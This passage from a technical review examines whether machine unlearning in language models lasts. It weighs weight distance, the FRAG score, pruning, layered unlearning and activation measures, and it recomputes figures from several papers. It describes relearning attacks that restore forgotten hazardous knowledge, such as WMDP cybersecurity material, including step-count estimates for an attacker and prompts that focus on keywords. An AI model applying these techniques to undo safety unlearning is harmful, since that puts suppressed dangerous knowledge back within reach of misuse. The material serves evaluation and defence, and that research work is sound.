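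They trust distance more because of an existing fine-tuning method that they used to create barriers. It produced a larger barrier than the other unlearning methods but moved the weights relatively little, and its models relearned more than those of two methods that moved the weights far. On CIFAR-100, however, it resisted relearning well, so the preference for distance rests mainly on one method on one dataset.

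Barriers may also be a poor guide to relearning speed because a barrier describes only the straight line between two models, and training doesn't have to follow that line. If a curved path leads around the barrier, training can follow it instead.

### Straight and curved paths between unlearned models

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, studied both kinds of path on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. *Mode connectivity* is the finding that separately trained networks can often be joined by a path along which the loss stays low. Most of their paths join two unlearned models that started from the same original but differ in random seed, training procedure or unlearning method. With θ₁ and θ₂ as the two sets of weights and t running from 0 to 1, the paths are

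$$\text{straight: } (1-t)\,\theta_1 + t\,\theta_2, \qquad \text{curved: } (1-t)^2\,\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_{\text{mid}} + t^2\,\theta_2$$

The straight path needs no training, but for the curved path Cheng and Amiri train $\theta_{\text{mid}}$ to optimize the total loss along the curve. They test 16 evenly spaced models on each path. A barrier on the retain set is a rise in loss, as usual, but a barrier on the forget set is a drop in loss, where the model gives the forgotten answers again.

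On MUSE, a smooth path connected two NPO models with different seeds, and forgetting and retain scores stayed good along it. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU also gave smooth paths in some cases, but those paths connected models that had unlearned badly.

A smooth path therefore doesn't show that unlearning worked well. When Cheng and Amiri varied the sizes of the model and the forget set, the largest barrier on the forget measures fell from 18.1, for a 1-billion-parameter model forgetting 1% of the data, to 0.0, for an 8-billion-parameter model forgetting 10%. They report that unlearning got worse as the paths got smoother.

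The training procedure affected the barrier between two models more than the seed did. The largest barrier was 3.0 when the models differed only in seed, 8.8 when only one had seen its examples in a planned order, and 8.1 when only one was trained with an optimizer based on second derivatives. Models trained on the same loss can therefore end up in different basins.

Models in one basin can also differ sharply on privacy. Along a path between two RMU models on the MUSE news articles, the scores for verbatim text, forget questions and retain questions hardly changed, but the privacy score ranged from −100 to +100, where 0 matches a retrained model. If the privacy score changes continuously, some model on the path must score 0, and a developer could find it by testing models along the path, with little change in the other scores. Good scores on the other measures are therefore no evidence of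 privacy, and neither is being in the same basin as a private model.

Cheng and Amiri also followed the straight line from the original to the unlearned model. The model behaved much like the original for much of the way, and verbatim recall fell before question-answering performance did. They interpret this as suppression followed by deeper forgetting. The order may partly reflect how forgetting was measured. A small change in the weights can break an exact quotation. TOFU's forget quality, which also improved late, is a p-value that stays near zero until two distributions almost match.

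Cheng and Amiri also tested models along straight lines in weight space between retrained and unlearned models on TOFU. Most methods had barriers on the forgetting measures, even where both ends had similar utility, and only NPO had a smooth line. They conclude that most methods forget by a different mechanism from retraining, based on an earlier result that models joined by a smooth straight line tend to share internal mechanisms. In the distance measurements reported earlier, the retrained 1-billion-parameter models all differed from the original by no more than about 0.5% of its norm (calculated). Over such short distances, a smooth line for NPO is weak evidence that it removes knowledge as retraining does.

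They also tested relearning without any forget data. They unlearned the WMDP cybersecurity material with NPO and then trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid the forgetting. Averaging the weights of several models along a path made the forgetting last longer. Before the Wikipedia training, averaging had lowered forget accuracy from 24.1% to 21.5%, but both are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the drop doesn't show that averaging removed more knowledge.

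### How many steps back to the original

If the original and unlearned models are close together, a few training steps could in principle carry one back to the other. Suppose AdamW moves each of n weights by the learning rate η in one step. The length of the step is

$$\eta\sqrt{n} = 0.00001 \times \sqrt{1.2\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.35$$

NPO moved a Llama model of this size by about 0.75 on average over the TOFU splits. That is roughly two steps, if every weight moves in the right direction each time. (The figures here and in the next four paragraphs are calculated.)

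Real relearning takes longer, mainly because the attacker doesn't know the way back. The gradient points toward a lower loss on the training batch, which is not the same as pointing toward the original weights. Suppose all the weights have to move equally far and a share p of them move the right way in a given step. The progress toward the original is then

$$(2p-1)\,\eta\sqrt{n}$$

With p at 55%, covering a distance of 0.75 takes about 22 steps, and with p at 51% it takes about 108. With p at 50%, the step makes no progress. Relearning also slows when different batches push the same weight in opposite directions, because the steps partly cancel, and when the learning rate starts well below its peak, as it does in many training runs. Training in bf16 without a 32-bit master copy can also slow relearning and make a model look resistant to it, so the auditor should run the number-format check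 described earlier on the relearning code too.

However, the weights needn't return all the way to their original values. The answers may come back once training has weakened the suppression enough, and the weights may then be far from the original in other directions. An attacker can also raise the learning rate. At a rate of 0.0001, one fully aligned step has a length of 3.5, more than four times the distance NPO moved the model.

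Selective pruning moved the 1-billion-parameter model by about 120. By the same arithmetic, that distance equals about 350 fully aligned steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, or 35 at 0.0001. It would slow an attacker who had to restore every weight, but not one who needed to restore only a few. Chen and colleagues argue that resistance to relearning depends on which weights move, and dispute that total distance determines it.

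## Whether it matters more which weights move than how far

Two unlearning updates of almost the same size can differ greatly in how easily relearning reverses them. On Llama-3.2-1B, averaged over the three TOFU splits, Chen and colleagues found that NPO had moved the weights by 0.748 and RMU by 0.769. They then trained both models for one epoch on the forget and retain data together. Extraction strength, which is higher when a model needs to see less of an answer to complete it, rose by 0.205 for NPO and by 0.637 for RMU. The retrained model's score rose by only 0.007, so the unlearned models were not simply learning the answers from scratch.

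Chen and colleagues think an update resists relearning if it falls on weights that the forget set uses and the retain set doesn't. They propose a score for this, the *forget-retain alignment gap* (FRAG), which can be calculated without a relearning run.

### How the score works

The calculation starts with the original model. An auditor runs it on 128 short passages from each set and records how strongly each input channel of a weight matrix responds. Write $x_j^f$ for the strength of channel j on forget text and $x_j^r$ for its strength on retain text. Each weight then gets two importance values:

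$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \varepsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f + \varepsilon}$$

A weight is forget-critical if F is large and retain-critical if R is large. The constant ε only prevents division by zero. The auditor then squares every entry of the update to get D, and compares D with each set of importance values:

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

The cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they don't overlap. It covers all the attention and MLP matrices, joined into one long list.

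Take a matrix with four weights, whose columns are the input channels. Forget text activates the first channel twice as strongly as retain text does, and retain text activates the second channel twice as strongly as forget text does:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0.5 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0.5 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

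Three updates of the same length get very different scores:

| Update | Distance | cos(F, D) | cos(R, D) | FRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the top-left weight to zero | 2 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Set the bottom-right weight to zero | 2 | 0.22 | 0.87 | −0.65 |
| Change every weight by 1 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |

The last row shows why the score subtracts the retain term. An even change overlaps with everything, so its cos(F, D) is almost as high as the targeted edit's. On Qwen2.5-14B, cos(F, D) was even higher for random noise than for a targeted pruning method, at about 0.38 compared with 0.22.

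The score doesn't depend on the size of the update. Shrinking an update to a thousandth of its length leaves both cosines unchanged, even though the smaller update might not suppress anything. FRAG can therefore complement a distance measurement but can't replace it.

### Why relearning might miss some weights

A weight's gradient has its input activation as a factor. If a channel is zero on all the retain text, the weights that multiply it get a gradient of zero during retain-only training, so an edit to them remains. When the training data also includes forget examples, the channel becomes active and the gradient can reverse the edit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, so they test the score mainly on training that uses both sets.

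The argument is weaker for AdamW than for plain gradient descent. AdamW rescales the gradient for each weight, so a channel with a weak but nonzero signal can still produce nearly full-size steps. In the paper's comparison of optimizers, plain gradient descent recovered nothing from any model at the learning rate tested. The attacks that worked used AdamW or Adagrad, which also rescales the gradient for each weight.

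Scoring one channel at a time can also miss a selective update. Suppose a layer has two input channels, and the inputs are always (1, 1) on retain text and (1, −1) on forget text. Both channels are equally active on both sets, so F equals R and every update scores 0. But adding (δ, −δ) to a row of weights changes the output by 2δ on forget text and doesn't change it on retain text. Retain-only training pushes both weights in the same direction, so it never undoes this update.

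On the 3B model, the score doesn't match the results of retain-only training, which should be its easiest case. On the 10% split, extraction strength rose by 0.024 for RMU, 0.027 for NPO and 0.036 for the paper's own pruning method. Their scores, which the paper multiplies by 100, were 0.003, 0.000 and 2.295, respectively. The pruned model recovered the most, and the order of recovery was the same on the 5% split.

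### The rank correlations

Chen and colleagues compared the two predictors by ranking 30 models on each predictor and on how much extraction strength rose after training on both sets. The models came from five methods, three TOFU splits and two sizes of Llama 3.2. The comparison left out collapsed models and noise controls. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that a higher score on the predictor always went with a smaller rise in extraction strength.

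Across all 30 models, the reported correlation was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. The paper's own pruning method might favor FRAG because it uses the same importance values, so the paper also reports correlations for the 24 models that remain without it, which were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

The distance correlations can be reproduced from the paper's results for each split, but the FRAG correlations cannot:

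| Models | Distance, reported | FRAG, reported | FRAG, calculated from the published scores | Pruned or fine-tuned, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 | −0.60 | −0.64 |
| 24, without the paper's own method | −0.10 | −0.74 | −0.30 | −0.44 |
| 15 with 1B weights | −0.56 | −0.92 | −0.66 | −0.79 |
| 15 with 3B weights | −0.17 | −0.72 | −0.60 | −0.50 |

The published scores have only three decimals, so some models tie. Breaking every tie in FRAG's favor would still give a correlation of only −0.64 for all 30 models and −0.38 for the 24. The reported correlations may come from a different version of the scores, but until someone explains the difference, the calculated values are safer to use, and they still favor FRAG over distance.

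The last column replaces the score with a label that records only whether the method prunes weights or fine-tunes them. This label predicts recovery about as well as the published FRAG scores do. On the two Llama models, average scores for ordinary fine-tuning range from 0.000 to 0.007, compared with 0.393 and 0.941 for selective pruning and more than 3 for the paper's own method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG separates these groups much better than it ranks the methods within them.

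Among the 18 fine-tuned models, the correlation with recovery is +0.09 for FRAG and +0.38 for distance (calculated), so neither predicts which models resist relearning. Models whose weights moved further tended to recover more rather than less, probably because on the larger splits the weights moved further and there was also more forgetting to reverse. FRAG doesn't explain the opening example either, since RMU scores slightly higher than NPO, 0.004 against 0.000, but recovered three times as much.

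The noise test on Qwen2.5-14B fairly challenges the use of distance alone. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 moved the weights by 404, about as far as the paper's pruning method did, but left accuracy on the cybersecurity questions at 56.2%, close to the original 58.3%. Relearning had almost nothing to restore, so the large distance and lack of recovery were not evidence of lasting unlearning. However, the model with added noise scored 0.39 on FRAG and the RMU model only 0.185, so FRAG also ranked a model that had unlearned almost nothing above one that had unlearned something. An auditor can avoid this mistake with either predictor by first checking that the model has lost the targeted knowledge.

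### Forget-retain pruning

*Forget-retain pruning* (FRP) turns the importance values into an unlearning method. For each row of an MLP matrix, it ranks the weights and computes

$$S_{ij} = \text{rank}(F_{ij}) - \beta\,\text{rank}(R_{ij}) + \lambda\,\text{rank}(|W_{ij}|)$$

It then sets the weights with the highest S to zero, usually the top 3%. The β term lowers S for weights that are important for the retain set, and the λ term raises S for large weights, so that removing them has an effect.

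The ranks are essential. When Chen and colleagues instead pruned the same share of weights by the raw value of F, utility fell to zero. A large weight has a high F even if the retain set also depends on it, so the model's utility may still depend on a "forget-critical" weight.

These are results for the 1B model on the 10% split, before and after one epoch of training on both sets. For NPO and RMU, the paper also tested a second checkpoint of each when it varied the attack:

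| Model | Utility before | Extraction strength before | Rise after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.593 | 0.060 | 0.010 |
| RMU | 0.577 | 0.056 | 0.644 |
| RMU, other checkpoint | 0.581 | 0.035 | 0.426 |
| NPO | 0.402 | 0.096 | 0.300 |
| NPO, other checkpoint | 0.568 | 0.085 | 0.052 |
| Selective pruning | 0.499 | 0.131 | 0.144 |
| FRP | 0.408 | 0.062 | 0.059 |

The model unlearned with FRP forgot as much as the retrained model and recovered little, but its utility was almost a third lower. On Qwen2.5-14B, FRP lowered cybersecurity accuracy to 42.9%, and retain-only training didn't raise it. Accuracy on MMLU, which measures general knowledge, fell from 78.8% to 66.8% with FRP, while RMU kept it at 78.2%.

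The other NPO checkpoint recovered no more than FRP and kept far more utility. The paper doesn't explain how it differs from the first one, but the attack settings were the same. Checkpoints from one fine-tuning method can therefore differ as much as the two methods in the opening example. However, FRP recovered less under longer training. Extraction strength was 0.318 for FRP and 0.404 for this NPO checkpoint after five epochs, and 0.752 and 0.820 after ten. The retrained model was at 0.365 after ten epochs, so part of the late rise was new learning.

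Chen and colleagues ran several controls to show that the choice of weights causes FRP's advantage. At equal utility, RMU recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times as much as FRP. When FRP and selective pruning moved the weights nearly the same distance, FRP recovered less than half as much. In one such pair, selective pruning moved the weights by 86.3 and extraction strength rose by 0.173, while FRP moved them by 89.1 and extraction strength rose by 0.079.

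That comparison matches the models on distance but not on utility, which was 0.539 for selective pruning and 0.483 for FRP. Most of the difference disappears when utility is similar. On the same split, an FRP model with a utility of about 0.52 recovered by 0.156, while selective pruning recovered by 0.144 at a utility of 0.499 and by 0.173 at 0.539. The FRP model had forgotten more before relearning. Its FRAG score was presumably about 1.7, six times that of selective pruning at a utility of 0.499, but it didn't recover less.

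Anyone who wants to use FRP should also test β for themselves. In the paper's main table, the rows with higher β have better utility, as the formula suggests. But the paper's practical advice is to keep β at or below 0.05 when utility is critical. The main table also lists β as 0 for averages over splits that are reported elsewhere with β at 0.05.

### Other ways to predict relearning

Chen and colleagues also measured the loss barrier used in the earlier image-classifier study, along the straight line between the original and the unlearned 1B model. They found no barrier for any usable checkpoint from gradient difference, NPO, RMU or FRP. Only selective pruning produced one. This measure therefore doesn't distinguish FRP from RMU, although RMU recovered about ten times as much in the table above.

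*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* uses gradients instead of weight changes. For each weight, it averages the squared gradient of the loss on some text, which shows how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. It then measures how much the full set of averages changes during unlearning, relative to its original size. Across the 11 WMDP models in its relearning test, those with larger changes on forget text tended to recover more (rank correlation 0.65).

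This predictor also separates groups of models better than it ranks the models within each group. The five models that changed without collapsing all had sensitivity shifts between 6.1% and 7.6%, but their accuracy recovered by 6 to 30 percentage points. The measure is more useful for spotting collapse, since a large shift on unrelated text identified the models that resisted relearning only because they were broken.

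There is better evidence that the direction of a change matters. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* compared its loss filter, which removes the dominant directions from the activations, with versions that removed the same number of other directions. With 32 directions removed, accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions after relearning was 31.6% for the dominant directions, 36.9% for the next 32 and 37.6% for random ones. On the biology questions, with eight directions removed, the figures were 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%. MMLU accuracy was nearly the same across versions.

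The effect is moderate, at three to six points, but the comparison changes only which directions the filter removes. The result therefore supports the broad claim that updates can differ in how well they resist relearning for reasons other than size. It doesn't show that FRAG's weight-by-weight score is right, because the filter removes directions in the activations, each of which can involve every channel.

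### Experiments that would separate size from placement

A researcher could test this directly by using one unlearning loss and restricting training to a different set of weights in each run, such as the tenth with the highest F relative to R, a random tenth and the tenth with the lowest. They would scale the updates to the same norm in each matrix and compare only models with similar utility and forgetting before relearning. If the models trained on the highest tenth still recovered least, then which weights move would matter even when the distance is the same. Using fine-tuning throughout would also remove the difference between pruning and fine-tuning that dominates the present correlations.

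The opposite test varies the size of an update without changing its placement. Multiplying one update by 0.5, 1 and 2 leaves FRAG unchanged, so if the resulting models forget equally well but differ in recovery, the difference must come from something FRAG doesn't measure. Some scaled models will forget too little or lose too much utility, and the researcher would have to exclude them.

Both tests should include retain-only training, because the mechanism's prediction is clearest there and because Siddiqui and colleagues found that distance predicted resistance in image classifiers trained that way. Among the nine fine-tuned 3B models that Chen and colleagues trained on retain data alone, the rank correlation with recovery was −0.40 for distance and +0.29 for FRAG (calculated). That favors distance, but nine models are too few to settle the question.

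The retain text should also vary in form. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* traces recovery to sentence structure and found that paraphrasing the forget set into varied forms before unlearning consistently suppressed this recovery. TOFU's forget and retain questions share a format, so retain training may activate channels that would stay inactive on other text. A score computed with one retain set could then fail when someone trains the model on a different one.

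An auditor with a single model gains little from predicting the result of relearning, because the relearning test is short enough to run directly. FRAG takes about 25 seconds on the 1B model, while the shortest relearning run took about 30 minutes. The FRAG score could still help a developer choose a few of hundreds of pruned candidates for the full test.

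## Judging whether a small change means superficial forgetting

Researchers often take a small weight change as a sign that forgetting is superficial. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The update is small.
2. Removing stored knowledge takes a large change.
3. Therefore the knowledge is still in the weights.

Xu and colleagues conclude that durable erasure requires substantial change in a model's internal representations, which is close to the second premise. The argument is valid, but the first premise means little without a baseline for calling the update small, and the second is false for some kinds of knowledge.

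### How much change removal takes

Suppose a model with a single weight is trained to predict the average of 1,000 numbers. The average is 10, and one of the numbers is 20. Retraining without that number would lower the weight to about 9.99, so a change of about 0.1% is enough to remove the number's influence completely.

Linear regression works the same way. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, study how unlearned models differ from retrained ones, and in their linear setting one step leads from the original weights to the retrained weights:

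$$\theta_{\text{retrained}} = \theta_{\text{original}} + H_r^{-1}\,\nabla F(\theta_{\text{original}})$$

Here F is the forget set's share of the training loss, and $H_r$ is the curvature of the rest of that loss. The step is long when F has a steep gradient in directions where the rest of the loss curves little. If the forget examples had little influence, removing it completely takes only a tiny step. The formula is only approximate for a language model.

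On TOFU, the weights of a model that has memorized the answers can be close to those of a model that never saw them. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the 5% split, Zhao and colleagues report an average loss per token on the forget answers of 0.13 for the original model and about 2.5 for the retrained one. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 88% and 8% for a typical answer token (calculated). Yet retrained models of this size apparently differ from the original by no more than about half a percent of its norm, according to the earlier distance table.

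Rerunning the training probably accounts for most of that distance, but the table also allows an estimate of the part due to the missing authors. If their effect is at right angles to the difference between two runs, the squared distances add. Leaving out 10% of the authors instead of 1% then accounts for a distance of

$$\sqrt{3.255^2 - 2.781^2} \approx 1.7$$

On the 10% split, NPO moved the weights by 1.065 and gradient ascent by 1.311. This rough estimate suggests that the unlearning updates were not far too small to remove the authors. It doesn't show whether the updates went in the right direction.

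For knowledge from a short fine-tune, the auditor should therefore compare the unlearning update with the update that added the knowledge. Reversing the whole fine-tune removes everything it taught, so removing the knowledge never requires moving the weights farther than the fine-tune did. The table doesn't include that distance for TOFU. But if the original and retrained models started from the same base model, at least one of the two fine-tunes must have moved the weights by 1.6 or more, half the largest distance between the two models (calculated). Anyone who has the base model can measure directly how far the fine-tune moved the weights.

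Model editing, which changes single facts on purpose, is another counterexample to the second premise. Suppose a matrix W receives the activation k for "the capital of Peru" and produces an output that leads to "Lima". To make it produce a different output v, an editor can add a rank-one update:

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{\|k\|^2}$$

The norm of this update is ‖v − Wk‖/‖k‖, however large W is, and inputs perpendicular to k keep their old outputs. So a tiny change can alter a stored fact, though it may not remove it. If a reworded question produces an activation with the same length as k and a cosine of 0.5 to it, the output changes by only half as much, and the model may still give the old answer.

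Removing knowledge learned in pretraining may well require a larger weight change than removing knowledge learned in fine-tuning. A well-known fact appears in many pretraining documents, in many wordings, and other knowledge can come to depend on it. Deeb and Roger's results fit this, since relearning recovered pretrained facts more consistently than fine-tuned ones. But they compared accuracy, which doesn't show how large an update would have been needed to remove the pretrained facts.

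A direct measurement would need a model retrained without the facts, which doesn't exist for Llama or Zephyr. A lab could pretrain pairs of small models instead, but two long runs produce different weights for reasons unrelated to the missing facts. The second premise is therefore plausible for pretrained knowledge, but nobody yet knows how small a change must be to indicate superficial forgetting.

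Ending up near the retrained weights does not prove that unlearning worked, either. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Zhao and colleagues found that unlearned networks with similar weights could give very different outputs. Similar losses also did not guarantee similar outputs. Four methods that made a network forget a whole digit class all had zero accuracy on that class and a forget loss between 4.37 and 4.40. But the typical difference from the retrained model's outputs on the forgotten images was 0.009 for one method and 0.509 for another.

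### Suppression that depends on the prompt

Another argument for superficial forgetting doesn't depend on the size of the update. On this view, fine-tuning adds a shallow mechanism that suppresses certain answers in certain contexts but leaves the knowledge intact. If so, changing the context should bring answers back without changing the weights. If a single mechanism suppresses the whole forget set, relearning one part should also bring back the rest.

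Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tested the first prediction by changing only the prompt. They removed each token of a question in turn and measured how much less likely the answer became, to identify the keywords the model relied on. On news questions that the unlearned model still answered correctly, its keywords largely matched the original model's in 70% of cases, compared with 35% on questions it now got wrong. The gap was much smaller on WMDP, at 24% against 18%.

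They then added a sentence to each prompt asking the model to focus on the original model's keywords. Averaged over six unlearning methods, this recovered 51% of the forgotten answers on news articles and 31% on the Harry Potter books, compared with 34% and 15% for the paper's baseline. The keywords come from the question, so they reveal nothing about the answer. But the procedure tries many combinations of keywords for each question, and each one is another chance to produce the answer by luck. Running the same prompts on a retrained model would show how many answers appear by luck.

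Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, tested the second prediction by trying to build several suppressing mechanisms, which they call inhibitors. Their method splits the forget set into parts, for example A, B and C, and unlearns them in stages:

| Stage | Unlearn | Retain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C and the retain set |
| 2 | A and B | C and the retain set |
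| 3 | A, B and C | The retain set |

The first stage has to suppress A without suppressing B or C, so it can't use a mechanism that covers all three. Relearning C later should remove only the mechanism from the last stage, leaving A suppressed. Relearning A should remove every mechanism that acts on A, including any shared ones, so B and C may return.

A toy classifier with 145 weights and two parts to forget, A and B, behaved this way. After ordinary unlearning, relearning B raised accuracy on A from 2% to 93%. After layered unlearning, relearning B raised accuracy on A from 1% to only 30%, while relearning A still brought accuracy on B back to 96%.

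In a tiny language model with one attention layer, layered unlearning created a barrier in both directions. Relearning one part raised accuracy on the other from about 33% to 77% after ordinary unlearning, but only to about 52% after layered unlearning. Qian and colleagues transferred most of this resistance to the ordinary model by copying in the layered model's attention weights, so the mechanism is in those weights, at least in this model.

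They also unlearned WMDP from Zephyr-7B, splitting the forget set into three parts. They then had the model relearn from multiple-choice questions or plain text in some parts and tested it on questions from the others. These accuracies, in percent, are averages calculated over the runs that relearned a single part. Guessing would give 25. SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

| Method | Relearn a later part, test an earlier one: questions, text | Relearn an earlier part, test a later one: questions, text |
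|---|---|---|
| RMU | 41, 47 | 44, 47 |
| Layered RMU | 30, 41 | 47, 52 |
| SimNPO | 51, 50 | 50, 51 |
| Layered SimNPO | 43, 45 | 41, 39 |

With RMU, the barrier again worked in one direction. Relearning a later part with questions left the earlier parts only five points above guessing. With SimNPO, it worked in both directions but more weakly. Under Qian and colleagues' hypothesis, the last stage may add either a shared mechanism or a separate one. The hypothesis can therefore explain both patterns, which makes the experiment a less strict test of it.

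The one-way barrier could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the model spends longer unlearning part A than part C. A is in the forget set for all three stages and C for only one. One could test this by unlearning A for just as long without retaining B and C in the early stages. If A then returned easily, the extra training would not be the cause.

The results with plain text suggest that layered unlearning hides knowledge better without removing it. After layered RMU, relearning on text raised accuracy on the earlier parts from 30% to 41%, so some of the knowledge was probably still there, unless the text for one part also covered questions from another. The method is also hard to extend to many parts, because the model has to tell each pair apart (ten parts make 45 pairs) and each stage needs its own careful tuning.

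### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu and colleagues approach the same question by asking which kinds of forgetting can be undone. They call forgetting *catastrophic* if performance on the retain set also drops sharply, and *reversible* if brief further training restores performance on the forget set. These two properties give four regimes, and the goal of unlearning is irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting.

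Their measurements concern activations rather than weights. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. For each layer, Xu and colleagues take the original model's top two directions and measure how far the average activation has moved along each. With $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for those two shifts in layer ℓ and L layers in total, the summary score is

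$$\text{mean PCA distance} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sqrt{a_\ell^2 + b_\ell^2}$$

They also compare the main direction before and after unlearning, and use CKA and Fisher information, both described earlier.

Xu and colleagues first tested a single unlearning request on Yi-6B, covering a set of paper abstracts and computer code. Depending on the learning rate, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 58% and 65%. CKA and the main PCA directions hardly changed, and relearning restored most of the lost accuracy. They call this reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting and say that accuracy on the retain set fell by only 2–5%. But their table seems to show that gradient ascent lowered it by at least 11 points, from 65.5% to 54.0% or lower.

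Repeated requests did far more. These are the results for gradient ascent, before and after relearning on all the forget data:

| Requests | Learning rate | Forget accuracy: before, after | Retain accuracy: before, after | Mean PCA distance: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000003 | 16.8, 80.8 | 14.4, 65.2 | 9.6, 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 9.1, 80.0 | 6.2, 65.0 | 11.5, 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.00003 | 36.3, 70.5 | 36.1, 58.7 | – |
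| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.0, 2.1 | 0.0, 1.8 | 133.2, 104.6 |

Relearning repaired the collapses in the first two rows but couldn't repair the one in the last row. Accuracy alone would not have distinguished them before relearning, since both kinds of model perform poorly, but the PCA distance was more than ten times as large in the last row.

Relearning on the whole forget set can teach a model the answers again, so "reversible" here doesn't prove that the knowledge survived. Xu and colleagues also tried relearning on other text with the model from their 4-bit test. Forget accuracy rose from 0% to 75.9% after training on retain data, and to 65.7% after training on unrelated data, which can't have taught the model the forgotten abstracts.

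But the relearned model may only have regained its general command of language. Accuracy on abstracts and code presumably counts correctly predicted tokens, and a model can predict many tokens of an abstract it has never read. Xu and colleagues compare relearned models only with the original, not with a retrained one, so we can't tell how much of the 65.7% came from the forgotten texts.

The last row of the table is evidence against the idea that a large change means real removal. That model had lost the forget set permanently, but only because it had lost nearly everything. The noise test on Qwen2.5-14B showed that a large change can even leave a model's answers unaffected. Longer unlearning can also move a model past its goal. When Zhao and colleagues ran gradient difference on TOFU, the average gap between the unlearned and retrained models' losses on forget answers fell from 2.4 to 1.1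 by step 31, then rose to 1.5 by step 60 (averages calculated).

Xu and colleagues did find a case where forgetting looked irreversible but the model had not totally collapsed. They combined gradient difference with WAGLE, a method that selects which weights to update. After 50 unlearning requests, forget accuracy had fallen from 78.9% to 27.8% and retain accuracy from 65.5% to 51.4%. Training on unrelated text then raised forget accuracy by less than four points. However, the 14-point loss in retain accuracy is considerable, and the reported relearning runs for this method used only retain data or unrelated text. In their main experiments, relearning on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance, so they call this result only seemingly irreversible.

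They suggest using the PCA distance to predict whether forgetting will last. This often works within one model and method, but their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct show that it doesn't work across methods. A gradient-ascent model with a distance of 2.56 recovered from 0% to 77.2% on the forget set, while an NPO model with a distance of only 1.26 recovered from 20.6% to 43.6%. The score covers only two directions per layer, so it can miss changes in the others.

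Their explanation for the regimes depends partly on the size of the weight change. A small change near the output can shift the answers while earlier layers stay intact, whereas large changes in many layers compound and become hard to undo. The experiments varied the learning rate and the number of unlearning requests, which should affect the size of the update. Measuring how far the weights moved would show whether size explains the results, and comparing only models that remain usable would show whether size matters apart from general damage.

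### What each result supports

If the forgotten answers return in a controlled test, that is evidence that the model still stores the knowledge, however much unlearning changed its weights. A small update norm can help explain why the answers returned, but the test is still needed.

| Result | What an auditor can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Small norm alone | The weights are close to the original | Whether the knowledge remains. For fine-tuned knowledge, the update that added it gives a scale. For pretrained knowledge, there is no measured threshold |
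| Small norm, and answers return after quantization, noise or pruning | Some of the knowledge survived, if the retrained model doesn't improve as much under the same disturbance | How much was removed, and whether the answers that didn't return are gone |
| Small norm, and held-out answers return faster than in the retrained model | The forgetting was at least partly superficial | Where the knowledge is stored. Without a retrained model, the auditor needs facts that are independent of each other |
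| Large norm with lost utility | The model is damaged | Whether the knowledge was removed or only became inaccessible, which further training may reveal |

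## Forcing deeper change by distance penalties, noise and distillation

Several methods try to make forgetting last by changing how the model trains. SURE and low-rank adapters rely on higher learning rates. Chen and colleagues' forget-retain pruning removes selected weights. Other methods push the whole model away from its original weights, rebuild it from its own outputs, or look for weights where small changes don't undo the forgetting.

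The evidence that distance helps comes mostly from image classifiers. In language models, RMU moved the activations on forget text farther with the SOAP optimizer than with AdamW, and Choi and colleagues similarly suggest that a longer shift in activations may take more training to undo.

### Noise, distance and barriers in image classifiers

Siddiqui and colleagues turned their two weight measurements, distance and the loss barrier, into three training methods. The simplest, *weight distortion*, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then trains the damaged network on the retain set. The second method rewards distance from the original weights:

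$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{original}}\|$$

where γ sets the strength of the reward. The third builds a loss barrier at the midpoint between the two models:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - 0.001\;L\!\left(\frac{\theta + \theta_{\text{original}}}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint loss is computed on both retain and forget images. Training drops this term whenever the loss exceeds 50, so above that value the term no longer pushes the loss up.

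The first two methods never use the forget set. They damage or displace the network and rely on the retain images to restore only what those images support. The noise is large enough to damage the network. A common ResNet-18 initialization gives the widest layers weights with a standard deviation of about 0.021 (calculated), so adding noise of 0.02 comes close to reinitializing those layers.

Weight distortion and the distance reward resisted relearning far better than earlier methods. The midpoint barrier did less well on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. The models that resisted best also had the lowest test accuracy, which Siddiqui and colleagues describe as a fundamental tension.

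The distance reward and the barrier were also tested as a second phase, on models that other methods had already unlearned. Both made the unlearned material much harder to relearn, except in models unlearned with weight distortion, which already resisted relearning. TAR (tamper-resistant safeguards), a language-model method that simulates attacks during training, added no resistance in the same test.

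The distance reward needs careful tuning. When Siddiqui and colleagues used the same settings on a ResNet-34, which has almost twice as many weights, the model could again easily relearn what it had forgotten.

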